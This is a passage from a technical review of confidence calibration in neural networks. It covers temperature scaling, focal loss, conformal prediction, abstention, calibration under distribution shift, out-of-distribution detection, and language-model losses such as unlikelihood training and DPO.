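| CIFAR-100 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.013 |

Focal loss on its own did worse than cross-entropy on both datasets, as it had in Wang and colleagues' image experiments. MMCE and soft AvUC, which penalizes confident errors and unconfident correct answers, kept an advantage.

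On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling raised the ECE of all three focal-loss networks. With soft AvUC, ECE rose from 0.016 to 0.042. A developer who noticed this on held-out data would skip temperature scaling and keep the 0.016, well below the 0.054 that cross-entropy reached with temperature scaling. This is the strongest case for a special loss in these experiments. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller. Cross-entropy with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.022, and the best alternative had 0.019 but was about one percentage point less accurate.

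Karandikar and colleagues also improved temperature scaling by choosing the temperature with a smooth version of ECE instead of cross-entropy. Their calibration penalties still helped on average after this correction. But the penalties had more settings to tune than plain cross-entropy, which gave them more chances to produce a good run.

### Calibration in One Go against temperature scaling

A comparison from 2026 uses proper scores, which avoids most of the trouble with ECE. Kalampalikis and colleagues compared COG, their method of training the last layer more slowly than the rest, with an ordinary network corrected by temperature scaling:

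| | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, COG | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Cross-entropy, COG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8% | 95.8% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 89.9% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 70.5% | 1.78 | 1.08 |

COG was much more accurate than the weak baseline on CIFAR-100, so a good part of its large lead there probably reflects how well each network learned the task. Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned COG's learning rates on validation data but fixed the baseline's at 0.0001, a tenth of the main rate chosen for COG. They also cut COG's rates tenfold every ten epochs. By epoch 50 the rates were a hundred-thousandth of their starting values, so most of the 300 epochs can have changed the network very little. That amounts to a form of early stopping, which might have helped an ordinary network too.

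Matrix scaling, a post-hoc fix, was the best of all the methods on CIFAR-10, with a cross-entropy of 0.28 and an accuracy of 90.7%, but it failed to converge on CIFAR-100. With a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, COG and temperature scaling tied at 0.76, and matrix scaling was slightly better at 0.74. COG kept its advantage on the celebrity photographs, where using forty separate temperatures gave an average cross-entropy of 0.24, slightly worse than no correction.

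### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is mostly about focal loss, and much of it probably comes from how each group chose the exponent. Wang and colleagues chose theirs by uncorrected ECE alone, which lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and almost 14 on the newsgroup posts. The schedule that Mukhoti and colleagues used never reduced it by more than 1.3 points. Some of the focal-loss networks in the first study were therefore worse classifiers, and their confidence would not necessarily be easy to correct.

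The method used to choose the temperature also matters. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest validation ECE, which rarely makes ECE much worse. Karandikar and colleagues used cross-entropy in their main comparison. As with SMART, a correction fitted with cross-entropy can worsen a top confidence that was already about right. This is a particular risk with focal loss, because models trained with it often need little temperature correction.

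The gains that remained after a post-hoc fix were largest on datasets with 100 or 200 classes, where cross-entropy with the fix still had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.055 in the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues. With ten classes, its ECE was already near 0.01, which left little room for improvement. But the number of classes can't fully explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used a smaller network on CIFAR-100 and got an ECE of 0.014 from cross-entropy with the fix.

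Tao and colleagues tested whether good calibration before temperature scaling predicts good calibration after it. They ranked thousands of image classifiers from their collection by ECE before and after scaling. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The results on two other datasets were similar. ECE measured before scaling is therefore almost no help in choosing a network if a developer plans to use temperature scaling.

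This supports only part of the claim by Wang and colleagues. If good calibration made networks harder to correct, the correlation should be negative, not zero. The networks also differed in architecture, not training loss. Some of the result may be noise. ECE after scaling roughly doubled when Tao and colleagues used 100 bins and rose about fivefold with 500, and the rankings at those two settings were almost unrelated. Once scaling has removed the large differences between networks, the small ones that remain depend heavily on the number of bins.

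### A larger test, on predicting quantities

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, ran a broader comparison on 57 tabular datasets. Their networks predict a number, such as a price, along with a range of plausible values. Calibration here means that 90% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90th percentile, 50% below the predicted median, and so on. They measure the average gap over $M$ such levels:

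$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl|\alpha_j - \hat F(\alpha_j)\bigr|$$

where $\hat F(\alpha_j)$ is the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile at level $\alpha_j$.

The post-hoc fixes calibrated the networks significantly better than the training penalties did, for all three kinds of network tested. One reason is that some of these fixes come with a guarantee. With $N$ held-out examples, *conformal prediction* adjusts a quantile so that a new outcome falls below it with probability

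$$\frac{\lceil (N+1)\alpha \rceil}{N+1}$$

With 99 held-out examples and a level of 0.9, this is exactly 90/100. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the held-out examples. A penalty applied to training data provides no similar guarantee.

The penalties often did better on a proper score that also rewards narrow predictions. This is partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb rejected any penalty strength that worsened that score by more than 10% on validation data. For networks that predict quantiles directly, the conformal fix did better on both calibration and the proper score.

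They also found that combining a training penalty with a post-hoc correction did not significantly improve calibration over the correction alone, and it made the proper scores worse. Roschewitz and colleagues, who tested 420 models, likewise found calibration during training unnecessary when a post-hoc fix is available.

### Does better calibration catch more errors?

A special loss could still be worth using if it made wrong answers easier to spot, since temperature scaling can do little about that. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested five training methods that improve calibration. All five lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 with all four networks they tried. The table covers three of the methods:

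| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Wide network | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.845 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.860 |

Focal loss lowered ResNet-110's ECE from 0.041 to 0.016 and left its AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling can deliver this kind of improvement without retraining. Label smoothing hurt AUROC much more. The effects were generally smaller on CIFAR-100, where smoothing lowered ResNet-110's AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed the same general pattern.

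Two measures that Moon and colleagues also used help to locate the damage: the average error among accepted answers, and the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold lets through 95% of right ones. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 they were:

| | Average error among accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99% | 45.0% |
| Focal loss | 1.07% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 1.51% | 41.2% |
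| Label smoothing | 2.45% | 44.8% |

Label smoothing more than doubled the average error without letting more wrong answers past the 95% threshold. The extra errors must therefore be among the answers that the network ranks highest, which users are most likely to trust. Mixup shows the same pattern more strongly, and on all four networks it let fewer wrong answers past the threshold than cross-entropy did. Someone who wants to discard only the most doubtful answers could reasonably prefer mixup, but both methods are poor choices for someone who acts only on the most confident answers.

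Zhu and colleagues think a different kind of training can help. They look for *flat minima*, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. The idea is that a small change to the weights may flip an answer that was right by luck, but should not flip one that was right by a comfortable margin. They combined two techniques for finding such settings and compared the combination with what they regard as the best earlier method, the correctness ranking loss of Moon and colleagues. The combination separated right from wrong answers better and also improved calibration. The link between flatness and confidence is a hypothesis that fits their experiments, but they don't prove it.

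*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the criticism to methods for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes. Many popular ones, including some applied after training, also made ordinary mistakes harder to find. The paper again recommends flat minima.

### Training a classifier to abstain

The most direct approach is to train the network to learn when not to answer, but a confidence threshold needs no special training. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the first work on selective classification with neural networks accepted an answer when the network's largest softmax probability exceeded a threshold. To answer 90% of inputs, a developer with 1,000 held-out examples can set the threshold just above the 100th-lowest confidence.

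*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) separates the trained alternatives into two groups. Some networks have a second output that decides whether to accept the answer, and learn both tasks together. Others have an extra "abstain" class, whose probability serves as the measure of doubt. One early version of the extra class gives a fixed reward for abstaining, which controls how often the network abstains. Because the reward is the same for every example, it doesn't encourage the network to abstain on the hard ones in particular.

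*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) deals with this by keeping a running average $t$ of the probability that the network has given to each training example's label. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\,t \log p_y - (1-t)\log p_{\text{abstain}}$$

For a fixed $t$, the loss is lowest when $p_y = t$ and $p_{\text{abstain}} = 1-t$. If the network has given the right label an average probability of 0.3, training pushes it towards a 70% probability of abstaining, and if the average is 0.95, towards 5%. Like the record of past answers that Moon and colleagues use, the running average stops being useful once the network has memorized an example, because $t$ approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

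*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) argues that networks trained to abstain beat ordinary ones at selective classification because the training produces a classifier that does better on new data, not because the networks learn when to abstain. The abstention output itself was a poor guide to errors. When the researchers kept the trained networks but selected answers by the ordinary class scores instead, results improved at every level of coverage and on every dataset they tested, with no extra computation.

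## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

Developers fit temperatures and abstention thresholds on held-out examples that resemble the training data. In use, a model also receives data from new cameras and hospitals, and images of objects outside its classes. Under such a distribution shift, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so a correction fitted on familiar data removes too little of the overconfidence. For some models, it is worse than no correction.

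### A temperature fitted to the wrong accuracy

The overconfident classifier from earlier gives every image logits of 8, 4 and 2. It gets 90% of familiar images right, and a temperature of 1.56 brings its confidence to 0.91. Suppose a new camera lowers its accuracy to 70% without changing the logits. The corrected confidence is still 0.91, which is 21 points too high. A temperature of about 3.1 would fix this, but finding that value requires labelled examples from the new camera.

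Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on online adverts, replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The temperatures came from undistorted data. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceed:

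| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advert clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advert clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

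("Dropout" means averaging many runs of one network with dropout switched on.)

On the photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but less as the distortions grew. On CIFAR-10, it cut the median ECE by about 60% but the upper quartile by less than 40%. On the advert data, it made calibration worse. The network had trained on each of its 37 million examples only once, so it had little chance to become overconfident, and the fitted temperature probably raised its confidence slightly. Once accuracy fell, its confidence would have needed to be lowered instead.

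### When the correction raises confidence

The same thing happens with recent image models. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ImageNet, so temperature scaling makes them more confident. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and temperature scaling raises its average confidence to 86%. A shift in the inputs then lowers accuracy to 70% and reduces both the corrected and uncorrected confidence by five points. The uncorrected model is now 2 points too confident, and the corrected model is 11 points too confident.

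Hekler and colleagues fitted four corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. For the EVA model, all four made calibration worse than no correction at the two highest strengths. Temperature scaling added 0.018 to expected calibration error (ECE) at the fourth strength and 0.034 at the fifth.

Two sets of undistorted photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection gathered the same way as the original, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. Without correction, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 lowered the newer models' ECE by 0.022 to 0.037 and raised the older models' ECE by 0.016 to 0.051. Corrections worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the older Vision Transformer,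 which started out overconfident, were still better calibrated with corrections on both sets.

A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore a reason for caution if a developer expects the data to change. But even under severe shift, the newer models were still better calibrated than the older ones after correction, so a low temperature isn't a reason to avoid them.

The newer models' robustness didn't carry over to photographs of skin lesions. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on such photographs, the models' ECE and error rate both rose as distortions grew, as they do in older networks. The researchers conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from the models' design.

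### Confidence far from the data

The structure of most image networks makes them highly confident on inputs far enough from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logit of class $k$ is a linear function of the input $x$, $v_k^\top x + a_k$.

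Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path can't leave one and come back to it later. Because there are finitely many, the path must eventually stay in one region for good. If class $k$ has the steepest logit along the path there, its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)^\top x \,-\, (a_k - a_l)}}$$

Every $(v_k - v_l)^\top x$ is positive, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes $v$ in a region, and identical slopes would be unlikely in a trained network.

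Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ divides the exponents by $T$, but they still grow without bound. With two classes and a logit gap of $\alpha$, confidence reaches 0.999 at $\alpha = 6.9$. A temperature of 3 only triples the gap needed, to 20.7. More elaborate corrections are subject to the limit described earlier, because a meaningless input can produce the same logits as a clear photograph of a dog.

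Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits approach zero with distance from the training examples, so far from those examples they give all classes nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because their pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

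### Training on unrelated inputs

If a correction to the outputs can't solve the problem, training might. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) propose *outlier exposure* in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Alongside each labelled example $x$, the network sees an unrelated input $x'$ that belongs to none of the $K$ classes, and it learns to give every class the same probability:

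$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(-\log p_k(x')\bigr)$$

The second term is the one that label smoothing adds to cross-entropy, but here it applies only to inputs that have no right answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR networks for ten epochs with $\lambda = 0.5$, using a huge collection of small web images as outliers. They then tested them on kinds of outlier that hadn't appeared in training. The AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of film reviews, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it rose from 0.616 to 0.893. These AUROCs measure how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether it got better at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar inputs.

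The method works best with real, varied outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained with noised images as outliers, the network memorized the noise pattern and did no better on new outliers. Images from a generative network also worked less well than real ones. Variety mattered more than quantity. On another detection measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, a CIFAR-10 network scored 78.5% with outliers from 10 of CIFAR-100's classes and 85.1% with 30, and adding more classes barely helped. A random 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the full collection.

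The outliers used in training needn't resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive later. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers learned to give low confidence to emojis. But the outliers shouldn't be too easy to distinguish from the ordinary training examples. In the text experiments, detection was better when the researchers first processed the outliers to look more like the training text, probably because the network could otherwise rely on superficial cues.

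Outlier exposure does not directly train the network on shifted inputs that still have a right answer, and most of the shifts in this section produce such inputs. For a blurred photograph of a dog, for example, the ideal confidence lies somewhere between certainty and a uniform guess, but the loss includes no examples of this kind.

### Guarding against the worst nearby input

Hein and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, with random noise as the outliers. In a stronger version, they search around each noise image $x'$ for the small change that raises confidence most, and then train the network to lower its confidence there. The added loss is

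$$\max_{\|u - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \log \max_k p_k(u)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. They used 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The table shows a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on several kinds of input, where 0.1 is the lowest possible:

| | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst case near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
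| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Training on noise alone left the network almost completely confident in slightly altered noise, and the worst-case version fixed this without reducing accuracy. Neither version changed the network's confidence in CIFAR-100 images, which show real objects much like those in CIFAR-10. Both methods are therefore weakest on unfamiliar inputs that look plausible, which users are also most likely to submit. The theorem still applies after worst-case training. The network still reached 99.9% confidence when Hein and colleagues multiplied noise by a large enough number, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

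Training with real photographs as outliers doesn't stop small changes to an input from making a network overconfident. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) show a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure that had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, an animal outside its ten classes. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01, which is barely visible, made the network overconfident.

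Searching for the worst change can miss it, so Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a guaranteed upper limit on confidence. They work out the highest and lowest value each unit in the first layer could take if every pixel moved by up to $\epsilon$, then pass those ranges through the network layer by layer up to the logits. The resulting ranges limit how far any logit can exceed another, and therefore how high confidence can go. Training then lowers this limit. For the chimpanzee, their network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% under every permitted change.

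The guarantee causes problems when outliers resemble the training classes. The web images still included some objects from CIFAR-10's classes, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the worst-case loss only to the easier outliers (80% of all outliers in the chimpanzee example) and the plain loss to the rest. A later method, ProoD, from *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), combines guarantees near outliers with high accuracy. It also provably avoids the overconfidence far from the data that Hein and colleagues had described.

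### Eight realistic shifts

Noise and artificial blur are poor imitations of the changes a new hospital scanner introduces. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic changes on eight tasks. Four were medical: mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another database, eye photographs from other countries and tissue slides from other hospitals. Of the other four, one used wildlife cameras in new places, one used drawings instead of photographs, and two used new subtypes of familiar animals and objects.

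They trained 420 models with five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing plus the entropy penalty. They paired each loss with each of ten post-hoc methods. They used the same penalty strengths for every task, 0.05 for smoothing and 0.1 for entropy, because a developer can't tune them on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

Among models trained from scratch without a post-hoc fix, smoothing plus the entropy penalty did best, with the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with new subtypes, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty did this consistently on its own. Both lower confidence, so the combination probably works by lowering it further.

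With post-hoc correction, none of the special losses consistently beat cross-entropy, and after nearly every correction the differences between losses were not statistically significant. This agrees with much of the evidence on familiar data.

Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, and gave each texture a target that spread probability equally over all classes. They then fitted the temperature as usual. This improved calibration under shift across the tasks, even for mammograms, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a specialized method that uses the size of the logits to set a separate temperature for each input. When both kinds of method used textures, their results did not differ significantly.

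Suppose, for example, that the classifier with logits of 8, 4 and 2 also gives those logits to the textures. Adding one texture for every ten familiar images then raises the fitted temperature from 1.56 to 1.94, which lowers confidence from 0.91 to 0.85. On the shifted images, where accuracy is 70%, confidence is then 15 points too high instead of 21. On familiar images, it goes from 1 point too high to 5 points too low.

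Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. The trade-off is unavoidable with a single temperature, because the same temperature applies to every input. The textures mainly determine how much extra caution to add, and the best amount varied by task. The researchers chose 10% after comparing several amounts on these same datasets, which may make the method look slightly better than it would on a new dataset.

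Measuring how unusual each input is should, in principle, avoid the trade-off. Roschewitz and colleagues tried a method that adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's internal features are from those of familiar images. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and made little difference on several other tasks.

Starting from a large pretrained model helped more reliably. Fine-tuned models were better calibrated under distribution shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction they received. A comparison of two networks of the same size, only one of them pretrained, showed that pretraining, not size, was responsible.

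### Averaging several networks

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged. Its confidence falls when its members disagree, which tends to happen on unfamiliar inputs. If three networks all give "dog" a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95. If one instead ranks "wolf" highest and gives "dog" only 0.02, the average drops to 0.64. A single temperature can't produce this effect, because it is the same for every input, whether or not the networks disagree.

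In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks had by far the lowest upper-quartile ECE on both sets of photographs. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under moderate or severe shift, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. Ensembles of five gave most of the improvement, but still require training and running five networks. On the advert data, the ensemble had a better Brier score than a single network but no better ECE.

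Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging three networks in an ensemble improved calibration under shift with every correction they tried. Correcting each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while correcting the average gave better calibration on familiar data. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks makes the combined predictions slightly underconfident on familiar inputs. Correcting the average removes that underconfidence, which would have helped after a shift.

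Adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse on both familiar and shifted data, presumably because the ensembles' confidence was already low enough. The best results overall came from fine-tuning pretrained models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and then averaging them.

Results from drug discovery are less encouraging. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) used a company's records from 15 laboratory tests of molecules, divided into five periods. Their main setting used the first three periods for training, the fourth for fitting corrections and the fifth for evaluation. Platt scaling or Venn–Abers improved an ensemble of 25 networks on eight of the 15 tests. The benefit shrank as the fifth period's molecules differed more from the fourth's, and some corrections made calibration worse.

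The ensemble helped least on the tests where the data changed most. Seven of the tests belonged to particular drug projects, which move from one family of molecules to another. On five of those seven, the ensemble's calibration error did not differ significantly from a single network's. Friesacher and colleagues suspect the cause is a change in the share of molecules that pass the test. Networks trained on the same old records will all have learned the old share, so their predictions can match and still be wrong. The best method in one period was often not the best in the next, and the researchers recommend re-evaluating the models whenever new data arrive.

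## How are language models trained to give bad text low probability?

A classifier chooses from a short list, so raising the right class's probability lowers the others. A language model can write more texts than anyone could list, and the standard loss uses only one of them, the reference text in the training data. It scores each token of the reference given the reference tokens before it. It never scores a complete text written by the model, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad one. Most datasets for writing tasks also have only one reference per input (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022, *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*), so the model gets no direct training in comparing two plausible texts.

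### When the most probable translation is empty

Translation programs usually use *beam search*, which keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a slower search that always finds the model's most probable translation. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so this search can safely drop any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

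They ran the exact search on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was an empty one. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, never returned an empty translation, but only because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, beam search scored 30.3 and the exact search scored 2.1. A larger, carefully tuned model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences.

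The model isn't confident in the empty translation, though. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found that a German–English model gave the empty translation an average log-probability of −8.94, or about 1 in 7,600. Reference translations averaged −0.40 per token, so a 20-token reference would score −8.0, or about 1 in 3,000. Nearly all the probability goes to real translations, but it is split among so many wordings that none gets much.

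Label smoothing makes this worse. With a smoothing of 0.1, the reference falls to −0.51 per token, or −10.2 for 20 tokens, while the empty translation only falls to −9.41 and now ranks first. In beam searches with 512 partial translations, smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43% to 52.5%. The rest of the problem arises because the same end-of-sentence token closes texts of every length and keeps some probability even at the start. When Shi and colleagues gave each length its own end token, the share fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that smoothing usually makes the empty text outrank the beam-search output more often.

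Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, explain why the damage grows with length. If a model fits the smoothed targets exactly, its log-probability for a text of $T$ tokens is roughly

$$\log \hat p(y) \approx \log q(y) + T \log(1-\alpha)$$

where $q$ is the true probability and $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every token costs 0.105. Smoothing also guarantees the end token a probability of at least $\alpha$ divided by the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, any translation of 121 tokens or more must then rank below the empty one, whatever the input.

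They also checked calibration for whole texts. For each English sentence, they added up the probabilities of the 200 best German outputs from beam search and compared the total with how often the reference was among them:

| | Total probability | Reference among the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 9.7% | 13.6% |
| Smoothing of 0.1 | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| Smoothing, corrected afterwards | 12.1% | 13.4% |

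Müller and colleagues had found that smoothed translation models were well calibrated on the next token. The two results are compatible because slight underconfidence in each token becomes large when dozens of token probabilities are multiplied together. The correction subtracts a small constant from every token's probability and rescales the results. The theoretically recommended constant raised the total to only 6.7%, so the last row uses a constant 100 times larger.

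### Penalizing bad tokens directly

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, add a penalty for giving probability to tokens that should not come next. If $C_t$ is the set of bad tokens at step $t$, the loss is

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The penalty for a bad token, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is 0.01 when the token's probability is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. Unlikelihood training therefore targets the particular wrong token that has too much probability, unlike focal loss. With $\alpha = 1$, once a bad token's probability passes 0.5, the update raises the logits of all the other tokens.

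Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short phrases in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They counted every earlier token in the passage as bad, unless it was the actual next token. In a second version, the model continues a passage, a program finds the repeated phrases in its continuation, and training penalizes the tokens in them. This version substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates.

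The loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the next word is a repeat half the time and a new word otherwise, then with $\alpha = 1$ the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the repeat a probability of one third. Less accurate probabilities may be acceptable in exchange for less repetitive text. The method also needs a way to recognize bad tokens, and a short program can find repeated phrases but not false statements.

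### Ranking whole texts

The method of Zhao and colleagues, sequence likelihood calibration, compares complete texts:

1. Fine-tune a model on the references as usual.
2. Have it write several candidate texts for each training input.
3. Score each candidate's similarity to the reference, using the model's own internal representations.
4. Continue training so that more similar candidates get higher probabilities.

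For a pair in which $y^+$ is more similar to the reference than $y^-$, the simplest loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \beta - \log p(y^+ \mid x) + \log p(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the better text's log-probability exceeds the worse text's by at least $\beta$. A second term keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. Zhao and colleagues also tried a margin that grows with the difference in similarity, a loss on a whole ranked list, and a loss that maximizes the average similarity. On four summarization datasets, the simple loss improved overlap with the references by 4.3%, and the other three improved it by 3.5% to 3.6%. The trained models no longer needed corrections for length or repetition during search.

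"Calibration" in the method's name means that probabilities rank texts by similarity to a reference. A summary with one wrong date may be very similar to the reference but still false.

### Direct preference optimization

Many training sets contain no reference, only pairs of responses with a human judgement of which is better. Ordinary human-feedback training fits a reward model $r$ to these judgements and then looks for the language model $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut (DPO). The best $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so the reward can be written as

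$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

In the standard model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The last term cancels, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

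The DPO loss is cross-entropy on which response people prefer. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that DPO therefore fits preference probabilities, not the probabilities of the outputs themselves. The two can differ greatly. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses that start out equally likely, a perfect fit with $\beta = 0.1$ makes the preferred response about 4,800 times as likely as the other. If the dataset records only one verdict per pair, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows past that.

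### How both texts can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two texts. These invented log-probabilities show two ways to widen it, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Preferred text | Rejected text | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −50 | 0.69 |
| Preferred text rises | −45 | −55 | 0.31 |
| Both texts fall | −60 | −70 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the preferred text is about 22,000 times less likely than before, but the loss is just as good. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred text's probability *likelihood displacement*.

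It happens because similar texts share much of what the model has to change. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For DPO on a single pair, equations from *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reduce to

$$\text{change in } \log\pi(y^+) \;\propto\; \|s^+\|^2 - s^+\!\cdot s^-, \qquad \text{change in } \log\pi(y^-) \;\propto\; s^+\!\cdot s^- - \|s^-\|^2$$

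If $\|s^+\|^2 = 4$, $\|s^-\|^2 = 16$ and $s^+ \cdot s^- = 6$, the log-probability of the preferred text falls by 2 and that of the rejected text falls by 10, so the gap between them widens by 8.

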